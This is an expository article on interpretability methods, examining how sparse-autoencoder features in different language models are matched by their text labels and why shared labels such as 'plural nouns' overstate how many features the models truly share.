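# Matching features across AI models by their natural-language labels, and what the labels leave out

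## What it means to say that two models share a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Researchers in this field often report that two separately trained models have learned the same feature. For example, each model might have an internal part that responds to plural nouns. The evidence is often that a person or a language model examined each part and wrote a short description of it, and the two descriptions were similar. Whether this is enough evidence depends on what the parts are and what the researchers mean by "the same".

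### Activations, neurons and dictionary entries

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer adds to these vectors, and the model uses the final ones to compute a probability for each possible next token. The values it computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, while the weights, the numbers set during training, do not. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each token's vector has 512 entries and passes through six layers.

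A *feature* here means a direction or unit inside a model whose activation researchers believe tracks some property of the input. A direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer, and a unit is the simplest case, a single number. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, instead use the word only for the property itself, so that a model given the token "dog" may encode the features "animal" and "pet". Matching is a different task under each usage. Two models can both encode that a noun is plural even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other, because one model may use five units to encode what the other encodes in one.

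Neurons are the obvious units to compare. A neuron in a language model multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. Its output weights then turn that activation into a contribution to later layers. As Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, the input weights determine which inputs activate a neuron, and the output weights determine its effects downstream. Much of the trouble with matching by label arises because these weights are separate, so two neurons that activate on similar inputs need not have similar effects.

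Neurons also make awkward features, because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic and say the probable cause is superposition, in which a network saves neurons by spreading one feature over several of them.

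A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector $h$, expands it into a much longer vector $z$ in which only a few dozen entries differ from zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the equations for one common version:

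$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e,\ k), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z - b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to make the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ small. For the 512-number vectors of Pythia-70M, the largest SAEs that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained have 32,768 entries. Each entry is one item in a dictionary and counts as a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has two sets of weights. Its encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder weights determine what it contributes to the rebuilt vector. Dictionary entries tend to be easier to describe than neurons, but Solinsky and Pakhomov concede that whether an SAE has found the real units of a model's internal code is a subjective judgement.

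Entry 512 of one model's dictionary may fire on plural nouns, while entry 512 of another's fires on chemical formulae or never fires. An entry's position is arbitrary, because the SAE would rebuild every vector identically if all the entries were shuffled along with their weights. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two further obstacles. Some features may have no partner in the other model, and each model learns its own set of axes, so the same direction need not mean the same thing in both. The vectors often differ in length too (512 numbers per token in Pythia-70M, 768 in Pythia-160M). A researcher therefore has to find a feature's counterpart through something outside the two dictionaries: the words people use for the features, the texts that activate them, or the outputs they change.

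### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, someone runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, this is too much reading for people, so researchers use a language model instead, which they call auto-interpretation. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write short explanations for neurons in the older GPT-2.

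Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a later pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was nonzero. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the activating tokens, listed how strongly each had activated, and prompted Llama 3.1 70B to write a short interpretation. For one feature that fired on phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", the model wrote "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and added a note about return and reversal. Generating a million such labels would cost about $200.

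A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations are often concise and specific but miss much of what the feature responds to, and that labels based on an even sample from weak to strong can be too broad to mean much. They also expect 32-token excerpts to work poorly for features that depend on a longer passage.

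A label written from activating texts describes only what activates the feature. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, yet the texts that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues call this an output feature, and argue that such features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) partly addresses this with instructions for a labelling model to distinguish a feature for X itself from a "say X" feature, which fires on the small words just before X appears. The instructions also discourage broad labels where the evidence supports a narrower one. However, the evidence they require for a "say X" label is that X repeatedly follows the activating words, not that switching the feature off affects whether X appears.

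### The universality claim

Interest in matching features goes back to a conjecture called universality. It was the last of three claims that Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020 and called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their best example of universality was the curve detector, a unit that responds to a curved edge at a particular orientation. They found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. In the same four models, they found units that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse pattern on the other.

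In early work on the vision model InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units detect curves. Among other tests, they showed the units synthetic curves, rotated real images until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour started, and rebuilt the detector by setting the weights by hand. Their evidence that the same features appear in other models consisted of examples, which they called "anecdotal". They also saw that a match could mislead, because a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would fire on much the same photographs and still be importantly different features. They had not yet shown, as they wanted to, that the features themselves recur across models and not merely features that correlate with them.

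If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and what they learn from small models would apply to large ones that nobody has examined. If it doesn't hold, as Rai and colleagues note, each model needs a good deal of independent work.

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which two models can be the same. Functional universality means that two networks, or parts of them, give the same outputs for the same inputs. Algorithmic universality also requires the same steps, since two models that both sort strings correctly may use different methods. Representational universality means that the models' internal vectors contain similar information, for instance if every network represents a token's position in the text. Implementation universality means that individual components, such as neurons for French text, do the same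 specialised job in different models. Gurnee and colleagues add that each kind is usually a matter of degree.

A shared label is evidence mainly about the representational level, and only about a small part of it. If a dictionary entry in each model earns the label "plural nouns", both models probably hold some information about plurality. The label doesn't establish whether the two entries do the same job, which is a question of implementation and is what most readers would take "the same feature" to mean. It also doesn't describe any computational steps, and two models can both register a plural noun and then predict different words. Gurnee and colleagues worked at the implementation level and paired neurons without using labels. Across five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting point, they found that 1 to 5% of neurons fired on the same inputs, by their threshold.

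### One label, two features

In a constructed example, models A and B each have a dictionary entry labelled "plural nouns". A's entry fires on plural subjects. In "The dogs by the gate", it is active on "dogs" and raises the probability that the next word after the phrase is "bark" rather than "barks". B's entry fires on plural objects, such as "dogs" in "The girl feeds the dogs", and has no effect on any verb. A labeller who sees forty excerpts with plural nouns marked could give both entries the same label, which would be accurate for each but would omit these differences.

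This pair is a *label match*, meaning that someone judges the labels of two features in two models to be the same or similar. It is not an *activation match*, which requires that the two features fire on the same inputs to a stated degree. A report of agreement should also state whether it counts by sentence or by token, because the results can differ. In "The dogs chase the cats", A's feature fires on "dogs" and B's fires on "cats", so counting by sentence gives one agreement and counting by token gives none.

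The pair is also not a *causal match*, which requires that ablating or steering the two features changes the two models' outputs in similar ways, again to a stated degree. Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero or some neutral value, and steering with it means setting its activation to a value the researcher chooses. Ablating A's entry makes the model more likely to produce "barks", while ablating B's doesn't change the verbs.

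McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed a hand-labelled collection in which 101 features carry the label "plural nouns". The annotator's notes distinguish some of them. One fires mainly in object position within prepositional phrases, though the annotator suspected that this might be spurious, and others predict "are" and "were". McCann argues that a label can accurately describe every feature that carries it without identifying any of them.

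Solinsky and Pakhomov also measured effects. They took pairs such as "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", replaced a feature's value on the subject noun with its value in the other sentence, and recorded how far the model's preference between singular and plural verbs shifted. On their scale, 0 is no change and 1 is a shift all the way to the other sentence's preference. They report that only some of the features that are active on plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb. Among those that do, one responds most to words for people ("men", "children"), another to many concrete objects ("lamps", "buckets"), and another to art, learning and faith ("songs", "churches"). Yet in relative-clause sentences like the pair above, giving any of these features its singular value shifted the verb preference by almost the same amount, between 0.53 and 0.55. Features can therefore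 have nearly the same effect even when the nouns that activate them most are quite different.

The same data can be used to compare models, though Solinsky and Pakhomov did not set out to do so. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each have one dominant plural-marking feature in the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Giving that feature its singular value in a plural sentence moves the verb preference 56% of the way toward singular in Gemma and 46% in Llama, which looks like a match. Giving it its plural value in a singular sentence moves the preference 26% of the way toward plural in Gemma and 69% in Llama. Whether the two features count as a causal match therefore depends on which swap a researcher runs and how large a difference she will accept.

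Two more terms help quantify the gap between labels and tests. *Overcounting* is reporting more shared features than would pass the activation or causal test that the claim implies. The *confirmed share* is the fraction of label matches that also pass a stated activation or causal test. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers find 200 label matches between two dictionaries, and that 90 of these pairs fire on the same tokens above a threshold chosen in advance. The confirmed share for that test is 0.45. Researchers who report 200 features that respond to the same inputs have overcounted by 110. The 110 failures would not refute the weaker claim that both models hold the kinds of information the labels name, because that claim does not require the paired features to fire on the same tokens. Because the confirmed share counts only label matches, it leaves out features that fire alike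 but have different labels.

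## How features are paired by their labels

To pair features from two models' dictionaries by label, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when two labels mean the same thing. The strictest rule accepts only identical strings. Looser rules accept labels that share a keyword, have a high similarity score, or are classified as equivalent by a language model. A person can also set the labels aside and read the texts that activate the features.

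### Identical strings and shared keywords

Comparing labels as strings takes almost no judgement. The researcher puts every label in lower case, strips the punctuation, perhaps reduces words to their stems, and looks for labels that occur in both lists. This misses nearly every paraphrase. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) prints labels that GPT-4o wrote for features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2. One is "references to sports players, particularly their stats and achievements", and its partner in the next layer is "references to players and their performance statistics in sports contexts". Most readers would call these the same, but a string comparison would not pair them. Labels that do match tend to be short, like the "plural nouns" that McCann found on 101 features, so exact matching can also pair features with quite different meanings.

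When several features share a label, researchers must also choose whether a feature can have more than one match. If three features in model A and four in model B are labeled "plural nouns", counting every matching pair gives 12 matches, while allowing each feature only one partner gives 3. The one-to-one pairing is also arbitrary, because identical labels provide no basis for choosing which features to pair.

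Keyword matching is less strict. The researcher chooses words such as "plural" or "month" and treats features as related if their labels contain the same one, or assigns each label to a fixed category such as "syntax" or "places". This suits comparisons between whole groups of features, which Lan and colleagues defined by keyword, but works less well for individual pairs. In the labels that Balagansky and colleagues print, "data" appears both in a label about data structures in programming and in one about managing Salesforce records. The labels "terms related to health and safety issues" and "keywords related to cancer, fraud, and medical conditions" overlap in subject but share no useful keyword.

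### Embedding similarity and its correction

An embedding model turns a phrase into a vector, and its developers train it so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If labels $a$ and $b$ have vectors $e_a$ and $e_b$, their cosine similarity is

$$s(a,b) = \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a \rVert \, \lVert e_b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two label embeddings is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researcher computes it for every pair of labels from different models, then keeps either all pairs above a threshold or only each label's nearest neighbour, if its similarity is above the threshold.

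A threshold that looks demanding can be easy to pass, because labels from one pipeline share a house style. Of the sixteen labels that Balagansky and colleagues print for eight pairs of features, eleven contain "related to" or "references to". An embedding reflects this phrasing as well as the subject. A simplified model shows the effect. Give every vector length 1 and write it as

$$e_a = \sqrt{c}\,u + \sqrt{1-c}\,v_a$$

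where $u$ is a direction common to all labels in the house style, $v_a$ is a direction for the subject of label $a$ at right angles to $u$, and $c$ is the share of the squared length due to style. The cosine similarity then becomes

$$s(a,b) = c + (1-c)\,(v_a \cdot v_b)$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0.6. Two labels with unrelated subjects ($v_a \cdot v_b = 0$) then score 0.60, and a pair needs a subject similarity of only 0.375 to reach a threshold of 0.75.

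The usual remedy is to subtract the score that each label gets against unrelated labels. Let $m(a)$ be the mean similarity of $a$ to unrelated labels from the other model, and define $m(b)$ in the same way. The corrected score is

$$\tilde{s}(a,b) = s(a,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,m(a) + m(b)\,]$$

In the example, both means are 0.60. The correction lowers the score of an unrelated pair from 0.60 to 0, and that of a pair with a subject similarity of 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.20. It matters most when a researcher compares results across several pairs of models. Suppose a different pipeline labelled one of the models, and its phrasing differs enough that unrelated labels have an average similarity of only 0.20. The raw score of the pair with a subject similarity of 0.5 is now 0.40 instead of 0.80, but its corrected score is still 0.20. Raw scores would therefore make two models look more alike if the same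 pipeline had labelled both.

The "unrelated" labels are usually a random sample from the other dictionary, since most pairs of features have little to do with each other. The sample will include a few related labels, which raises the mean for labels on common subjects and slightly lowers their corrected scores. The threshold also has to change, because 0.75 doesn't carry over to the corrected scale. A sensible choice is a value that very few random pairs exceed.

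The correction removes a shared style but can't add distinctions that the embedding lacks. "Plural nouns" and "singular nouns" share a word and occur in the same kinds of sentence, so many embedding models will place them close together, even though a feature can respond to one and not the other.

### The judge's instructions

A language model given both labels can classify "plural" and "singular" as opposites. Comparing every pair this way is too slow, since two dictionaries of 16,384 features each make about 268 million pairs, but a researcher can use embeddings to shortlist a few candidates per feature and give the model only those. The resulting matches depend on how the prompt defines "the same".

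Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, wrote one such definition for a model that handles both images and text. For each SAE feature, they obtained one description from the image regions that activate it and another from the words that do, and a language model scored how well the two descriptions matched, from 0 to 1. They instructed the model to give 1.0 when the descriptions match exactly or when one is a clear specific instance of the other. The score is about 0.7 for a part and its whole, about 0.5 for different subtypes of one category, and 0 for different or conflicting concepts.

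Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *TRACE*. They built a dictionary of 800 recurring activation patterns in Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe each one three times, each time from a separate sample of 25 excerpts. They then asked the same model whether at least two of the descriptions identified the same specific concept. Different wording was acceptable, but a shared broad topic or a loose relationship was "not sufficient" under the prompt.

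The table applies both sets of instructions to four pairs of labels. The scores for the first three pairs are examples from the prompt that Liao and colleagues used. The other entries come from applying the written rules by hand, and a model judge might decide the close cases differently.

| Pair of labels | Liao and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "dog species" and "dog" | 1.0 | Probably a match (different wording) |
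| "dog" and "dog tongue" | 0.7 | No match (loose relationship) |
| "chihuahua" and "malamute" | 0.5 | No match (shared topic) |
| "plural nouns" and "plural nouns as objects" | 1.0 | Probably no match (one concept is narrower) |

Under the first rubric, a researcher counts four matches if the minimum score is 0.5, three if it is 0.7, and two if it is 1.0. The second rubric probably leaves one. The labels are the same in every case, so a count of matches means little unless the researcher publishes the prompt and the minimum score with it.

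The fourth pair resembles the constructed example of models A and B, in which B's feature fires only on plural objects. Even with that more precise label, B's feature would still match A's under the first rubric, because plural objects are a specific instance of plural nouns. Under the same rule, "chihuahua" matches "dog" and "dog" matches "malamute" at 1.0, but "chihuahua" and "malamute" score only 0.5. Features therefore don't sort into separate groups in which every feature matches every other, and one broad label in model A can match dozens of narrow labels in model B.

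This leniency was reasonable for Liao and colleagues because they were describing one feature twice. If the images that activate it mostly show malamutes while the text mostly contains the word "dog", the feature may well represent dogs in both cases. But when the labels describe two features in different models, the difference between "malamute" and "dog" may be a real difference in what activates them.

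### Judged pairs in published work

Two studies pair features across layers by their weights and use labels and a language-model judge only to check the pairs. SAE Match, a method by Balagansky and colleagues, reorders the dictionary of one layer to bring its weights as close as possible, in mean squared error, to those of another layer's dictionary, with exactly one partner for each feature. They first rescale the weights by the threshold that each feature must exceed to fire, so that differences in scale between layers count.

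To check the pairs, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the labels that the website Neuronpedia publishes for Gemma 2's features. They had started with the larger GPT-4o and switched when the results did not differ significantly. Each experiment involved about 1,600 judgements, from 100 chains of features followed through 16 layers. GPT-4o mini scored a pair 3 if the two labels were "about the same things", 1 if they differed in topic or meaning, and 2 if the case was unclear. In one example in the prompt, a label about data classification and a label about scientific measurement score 2, though they have little in common beyond being technical. The paper reports a score of 3 as "SAME" and defines that as identical meanings, a stricter standard than the one in the prompt.

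Pairs with closer weights more often received the verdict "SAME", which supports the matching method. Label similarity also fell gradually as the layers grew further apart, and Balagansky and colleagues describe it as significant for about five layers. They measured similarity by averaging the three scores, so an average of 2 could mean that every pair was unclear, or that half were the same and half unrelated.

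Below the tenth layer, the judge rated almost no pairs as the same. Paired features there still sometimes fired together, so some may correspond in ways their labels don't show. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features respond to several things at once and are hard to describe, but they put more weight on a second explanation, that the early dictionaries differ in how many features are active at a time. The average is 141 per token in layer 2, 59 in layer 3 and 125 in layer 4. When they substituted dictionaries with more even averages, the pairing predicted the next layer's vectors better, which suggests that some of the original pairs were wrong. Comparing labels alone cannot distinguish a wrong pair from a correct pair with poor labels.

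Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, ran a smaller, better-controlled check. Their method trains the features in each layer to predict the features in the next. They sampled 50 features from layer 17 of GPT-2 Large and paired each with the feature in the next layer that it connected to most strongly. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying layer 17's decoder weights by the next layer's encoder weights. They did the same for e2e-SAE, an earlier method that trains features to preserve the model's output. Qwen2.5-72B described each feature from ten passages that activated it. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not told which method had produced each pair, then judged whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept.

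The judge accepted 72% of the pairs from the new method, 48% of those from e2e-SAE and 2% of random pairs. With 50 pairs per method, the judge accepted 36 from the new method and 24 from e2e-SAE. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.024) but would be smaller if a few verdicts changed. Kaneko and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that they have no blinded human studies.

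The random pairs are the most useful part of this design for anyone matching by label. They show that the judge did not accept descriptions as a match merely because they sounded alike, which is a danger when one model has written them all. But a 2% acceptance rate for random pairs is low only when another method has already selected the candidates. If a researcher searched a dictionary of 16,384 features for partners using labels alone, a judge with that rate would accept about 330 candidates for a typical feature. The 2% estimate is also rough because it comes from one accepted pair out of 50.

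Both studies compare layers of one model, which is easier than comparing two models. Because each layer only adds to its input vector, neighbouring layers have much in common before any feature training. Kaneko and colleagues measured this by using a layer's unchanged vector to predict the next layer's feature scores. Across eight models, this accounted for about 32% of the variance on average, compared with 59% for their trained method. Two separately trained models have no such common vector, so neither the 72% nor the five-layer persistence is an estimate of how many features two models share.

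### Reading the activating texts

A person can check a proposed pair by comparing the two sets of activating texts side by side. Users of DECODE, a visual tool for finding faulty labels, compare features within one dictionary this way. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed it partly to catch cases where two features divide a concept arbitrarily, for instance by firing on different subsets of mathematical terms with no discernible distinction. Each feature looks coherent alone, so the fault appears only when the two are compared.

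Users of DECODE assess a label by first looking for a pattern in the activating texts and only then comparing it with the label. The order matters because a reader who sees the label "plural nouns" first will tend to find plural nouns, and may overlook that all of them are objects. When comparing features from two models, the researcher can take the same precaution by hiding both labels until the reader has written down what each set of texts has in common. The researcher also has to decide how many texts to show, whether to include weak activations, and how to settle disagreements between readers.

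According to Kim and colleagues, studies that inspect features by hand typically cover only around a hundred, while a dictionary holds from 16,384 to 262,144. Their own system uses a classifier to extend a small set of human decisions to the remaining features, so a person has still not looked at most of them. Checking a random sample of a hundred pairs matched by label would at least give an estimate of the error rate, as long as the researcher samples from all the matches and not just the most convincing ones.

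### Disagreement between labellers

All of these procedures take the labels as given, but a label depends on the labeler as well as the feature. Kim and colleagues report that different "explainers" (language models prompted to write labels) often produce contradictory labels for the same feature, because they differ in their assumptions and typical wording. If one explainer labels model A's features and another labels model B's, some features will fail to match for this reason alone.

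Even a single explainer is inconsistent. In the study by Garg and colleagues, 546 dictionary entries received at least two clear descriptions from the same model, based on different samples of text. The judge found two descriptions that agreed for 422 entries and none for the other 124, so 23% of the entries failed to match themselves under that rubric. The rate for a single pair of descriptions could be higher, because an entry with three descriptions passed if any two agreed. Labels for two models with identical features would fail to match at a similar rate if the researcher labelled each model from its own sample of text.

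Using one explainer for both models reduces this kind of disagreement but can create false agreement. Kim and colleagues warn that even a consensus among several explainers may reflect shared biases. They note that labels commonly fail by leaving out a surface pattern, such as a common word ending, or the context, such as topic or tone. For example, if one feature fires on words ending in "-ology" and another fires on discussions of scientific research, an explainer that tends to overlook word endings could label both "scientific fields". Because the labels match, detecting the mistake requires going back to the activations, as a detection score does when it tests how well a label predicts them.

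A researcher can run two controls to measure how much of a result is due to the labellers. The first is to label one model's features twice, using the same two pipelines or text samples as the cross-model comparison, and record how often a feature's two labels match. If, hypothetically, they match 60% of the time, a 55% match rate between partner features in two models is close to the highest rate the procedure could have found. The second control is to run the judge on random pairs, as Kaneko and colleagues did, to find out how many matches come from the house style and the rubric alone.

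## How many features carry the same label

One label could fit dozens of features in the same dictionary, even if labellers agreed about every feature. A researcher who matched features across models by that label could not tell from the label which of them correspond. McCann calls this problem descriptive collision. The set of features that carry the same label is a *collision cluster*, and the larger the clusters are, the less a researcher can infer from a label match about any particular pair.

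### Counting labels in one collection

The labels McCann counted were made during research on circuits. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the features in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B that affect whether a verb agrees with its subject. They used four types of sentence, including "The secretaries near the cars", after which a model should prefer "have" to "has". For each feature, they estimated how much this preference would shift if the feature took its value from the corresponding singular sentence, and they kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold. They also identified the features used by a classifier they had trained to tell professors from nurses, which relied largely on gender. They then labelled all these features by hand, according to what activates them or what they make the model predict.

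McCann's reanalysis covers 722 of these features, which have 235 distinct labels. (The paper gives 470 features for Gemma and 277 for Pythia, with one duplicate, which would make 746. It does not explain the missing 24.) Of these labels, 129 belong to a single feature each. The other 106 cover 593 features, so 82.1% of features share a label with at least one other. The most common label is "plural nouns", with 101 features, followed by "plural animate nouns" with 36 and "promotes singular verbs" with 25.

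McCann reports a mean cluster size of 3.07, which is 722 divided by 235. This is an average over labels, but someone matching features starts from a feature, and a randomly chosen feature is more likely to belong to a large cluster than to a small one. If $n_\ell$ is the number of features with label $\ell$ and $N$ is the total number of features, the mean size of the cluster that a random feature belongs to is

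$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_\ell n_\ell^2$$

McCann lists the fifteen largest clusters, and their squared sizes add up to 14,588. Dividing that sum by the 722 features gives a mean of 20.2, and including the smaller clusters raises it to about 22. Much of this comes from the "plural nouns" cluster, which has 101 features. Without it, the mean would be about 9, which is still three times the published figure.

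### How much a label narrows the choice

McCann also measures how much information a label gives about which feature it belongs to. Suppose someone picks a feature $F$ at random and reveals only its label $A$. Before seeing the label, a researcher needs $\log_2 N$ bits to identify the feature, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Afterwards she needs only $\log_2 n_\ell$ bits, enough to choose among the features with that label. The average saving is the mutual information between feature and label:

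$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_\ell \frac{n_\ell}{N}\,\log_2 n_\ell$$

Suppose four of eight features share one label, two share another, and the last two each have their own. Identifying a feature takes 3 bits without the labels. Once its label is known, it takes 2 more bits for each of the first four features, 1 for each of the next two and none for the last two, an average of 1.25. The labels therefore supply 1.75 of the 3 bits on average.

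Identifying one of the 722 features in McCann's collection takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.50, bits, and the labels supply 6.65 of them, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits leave as much uncertainty as a choice among $2^{2.85}$, or about 7, equally likely candidates. This is lower than the mean of 22 because it is a geometric mean, which very large clusters affect less. The number of candidates varies widely, with 101 for "Plural nouns" but only one for each of the 129 features that have a unique label.

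If the 235 labels had covered equal numbers of features, they would have supplied $\log_2 235$, or 7.88 bits. Having so few labels therefore accounts for 1.62 of the missing bits, and their uneven use accounts for the other 1.23.

These totals pool two models, which is a problem for studying universality. If Gemma and Pythia each had just one feature labelled "plural nouns", the pooled figures would count the pair as a collision, even though a universality study would count it as a match. McCann's separate results for each model avoid this problem, and they show that labels are ambiguous even within a single model. The labels supply 61.8% of the necessary bits in Gemma and 80.9% in Pythia, leaving about 10 candidates in Gemma and 3 in Pythia. McCann attributes the difference largely to Gemma having more features on similar subjects.

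### How representative the collection is

The figure of 82.1% is a poor estimate of how often labels repeat in a whole dictionary. McCann's paper is a single-author preprint about one set of labels, and Marks and colleagues chose the features in a way that makes repetition more likely. Thirteen of the fifteen most common labels mention "singular" or "plural", and the other two are "she" and "he", as one would expect of features selected for their effect on verb agreement or on a classifier that relied on gender. The 277 Pythia features are fewer than one in 2,000 of the roughly 620,000 in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on that model.

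The small size of the collection has the opposite effect. If a label fits one feature in 1,000, a random sample of 722 features will usually contain at most one such feature, so the label will look unique if it appears at all. A full dictionary of 32,768 features would contain about 33.

Counting only identical strings also misses some collisions. "Promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three labels, but most judges would treat them as equivalent and group the features into one cluster of 41. A judge that followed the rubric of Liao and colleagues would also match "plural animate nouns" with "plural nouns", because the first is a specific instance of the second.

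Repetition across layers is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues used a separate SAE for each layer and component of the model, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in at least two layers. McCann argues that such features must be distinct, because an SAE feature belongs to one layer. But neighbouring layers have much in common, so an SAE in a later layer could find much the same direction. A label repeated for this reason would correctly reflect redundancy in the model. McCann concedes that some repeated labels may be benign in this way.

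The ten features labelled "she" all come from the same layer and component, as do the nine labelled "he", so redundancy across layers can't explain these duplicates. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 combinations of layer and component (McCann's text calls these 18 layers), an average of five or six features each. When a researcher compares one layer of model A with one layer of model B, five or six is a better guide to the ambiguity than 101, though McCann doesn't report cluster sizes for individual dictionaries.

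### Three ways to count the same matches

Suppose 60 features in model A and 41 in model B have the label "plural nouns". This split is invented, because McCann does not say how the 101 features divide between Gemma and Pythia. Counting every pair gives 2,460 matches, while allowing each feature only one partner gives at most 41. A researcher could also report that 60 features in A have a counterpart in B.

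To get totals for whole dictionaries, let $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the numbers of features with label $\ell$ in A and B, and add up over all the labels:

| What the researcher counts | Formula | 60 and 41 features | 120 and 82 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label pairs | $\sum_\ell a_\ell b_\ell$ | 2,460 | 9,840 |
| Features in A with a counterpart in B | $\sum_{\ell:\,b_\ell>0} a_\ell$ | 60 | 120 |
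| One-to-one matches, at most | $\sum_\ell \min(a_\ell, b_\ell)$ | 41 | 82 |

The last column gives the counts after a researcher trains larger SAEs and finds twice as many features with the label in each model. The number of pairs quadruples and the other two counts double, though neither model has changed.

Coarser labels have a similar effect. Replacing two labels with one that covers both never lowers any of the three totals, and it can create matches where there were none. For example, if A has ten features labelled "plural animate nouns" and B has ten labelled "plural inanimate nouns", none of them match. If all twenty are labelled "plural nouns" instead, there are 100 pairs, ten features in A with a counterpart, and ten one-to-one matches. A labeller who wrote "text" for every feature would give every feature in A a counterpart.

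The one-to-one count pairs features arbitrarily, although it looks cautious. Suppose that 15 of the 41 features in B each have exactly one partner in A that fires on the same inputs. If the researcher pairs features at random within the label, each of those 15 has a 1 in 60 chance of getting the right partner, so on average she will find 0.25 correct pairs, or 0.6% of her 41 pairs. If she tests all 2,460 possible pairs, she will find all 15 correct ones, which is also 0.6%. But if she reports the fraction of the 60 features in A that have a confirmed partner, the same 15 pairs give 25%. A reader therefore needs to know which count a study used.

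### Where coarse labels come from

Features share labels partly because the labels are short. Those in McCann's collection average 2.98 words, and 73% have three words or fewer. A label that short can name a category and perhaps one restriction, as in "plural animate nouns", but not the contexts in which a feature fires. Marks and colleagues put some of this detail in separate notes for 70 features. Of those notes, 39 contain hedges such as "mostly" or "mainly", so the annotators knew that some of their labels were incomplete. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that labels may vary with the annotator and the task. They were sorting features into broad roles, such as detecting whether a noun is plural or choosing a verb form, and "plural nouns" was precise enough for that.

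Longer labels can be just as coarse if the labeller generalises too far from the strongest examples. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Gemma 2 9B feature that Neuronpedia labels "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". The paper's own system, trained to write labels that lead to activating texts, described the feature as references to the Dart programming language, its core library and a file from Flutter, a toolkit that uses Dart. A language model then wrote text to fit each description. Its sentence about HTML buttons, written from the Neuronpedia label, did not activate the feature, while its sentence about Dart gave an activation of 135.5, above the highest value Neuronpedia had on record, 80.6.

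In another of their examples, GPT-5 labelled a Llama 3.1 8B feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". Nearly any English story told in the present tense would fit this label, but the feature seems to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. A sentence listing such titles activated it strongly, while one about an analyst who "checks" figures and "signs" a report did not activate it at all. These are two hand-picked cases with one sentence per label, but He and colleagues also tested 300 features per layer, with ten new sentences for each feature. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, 34% of the sentences written from Neuronpedia's default labels activated the feature to at least half of its recorded maximum, compared with 58% of those written from the team's own labels. Many of the default labels evidently fit much text that activates the feature only weakly or not at all.

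The usual procedure does little to prevent features from sharing a label, because the labeller sees excerpts for one feature at a time, without seeing what activates similar features. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite McCann's criticism that such labels don't distinguish well enough between features. They found Neuronpedia's labels uneven in quality, so they had a language model score them for specificity, among other things, before using them as training data.

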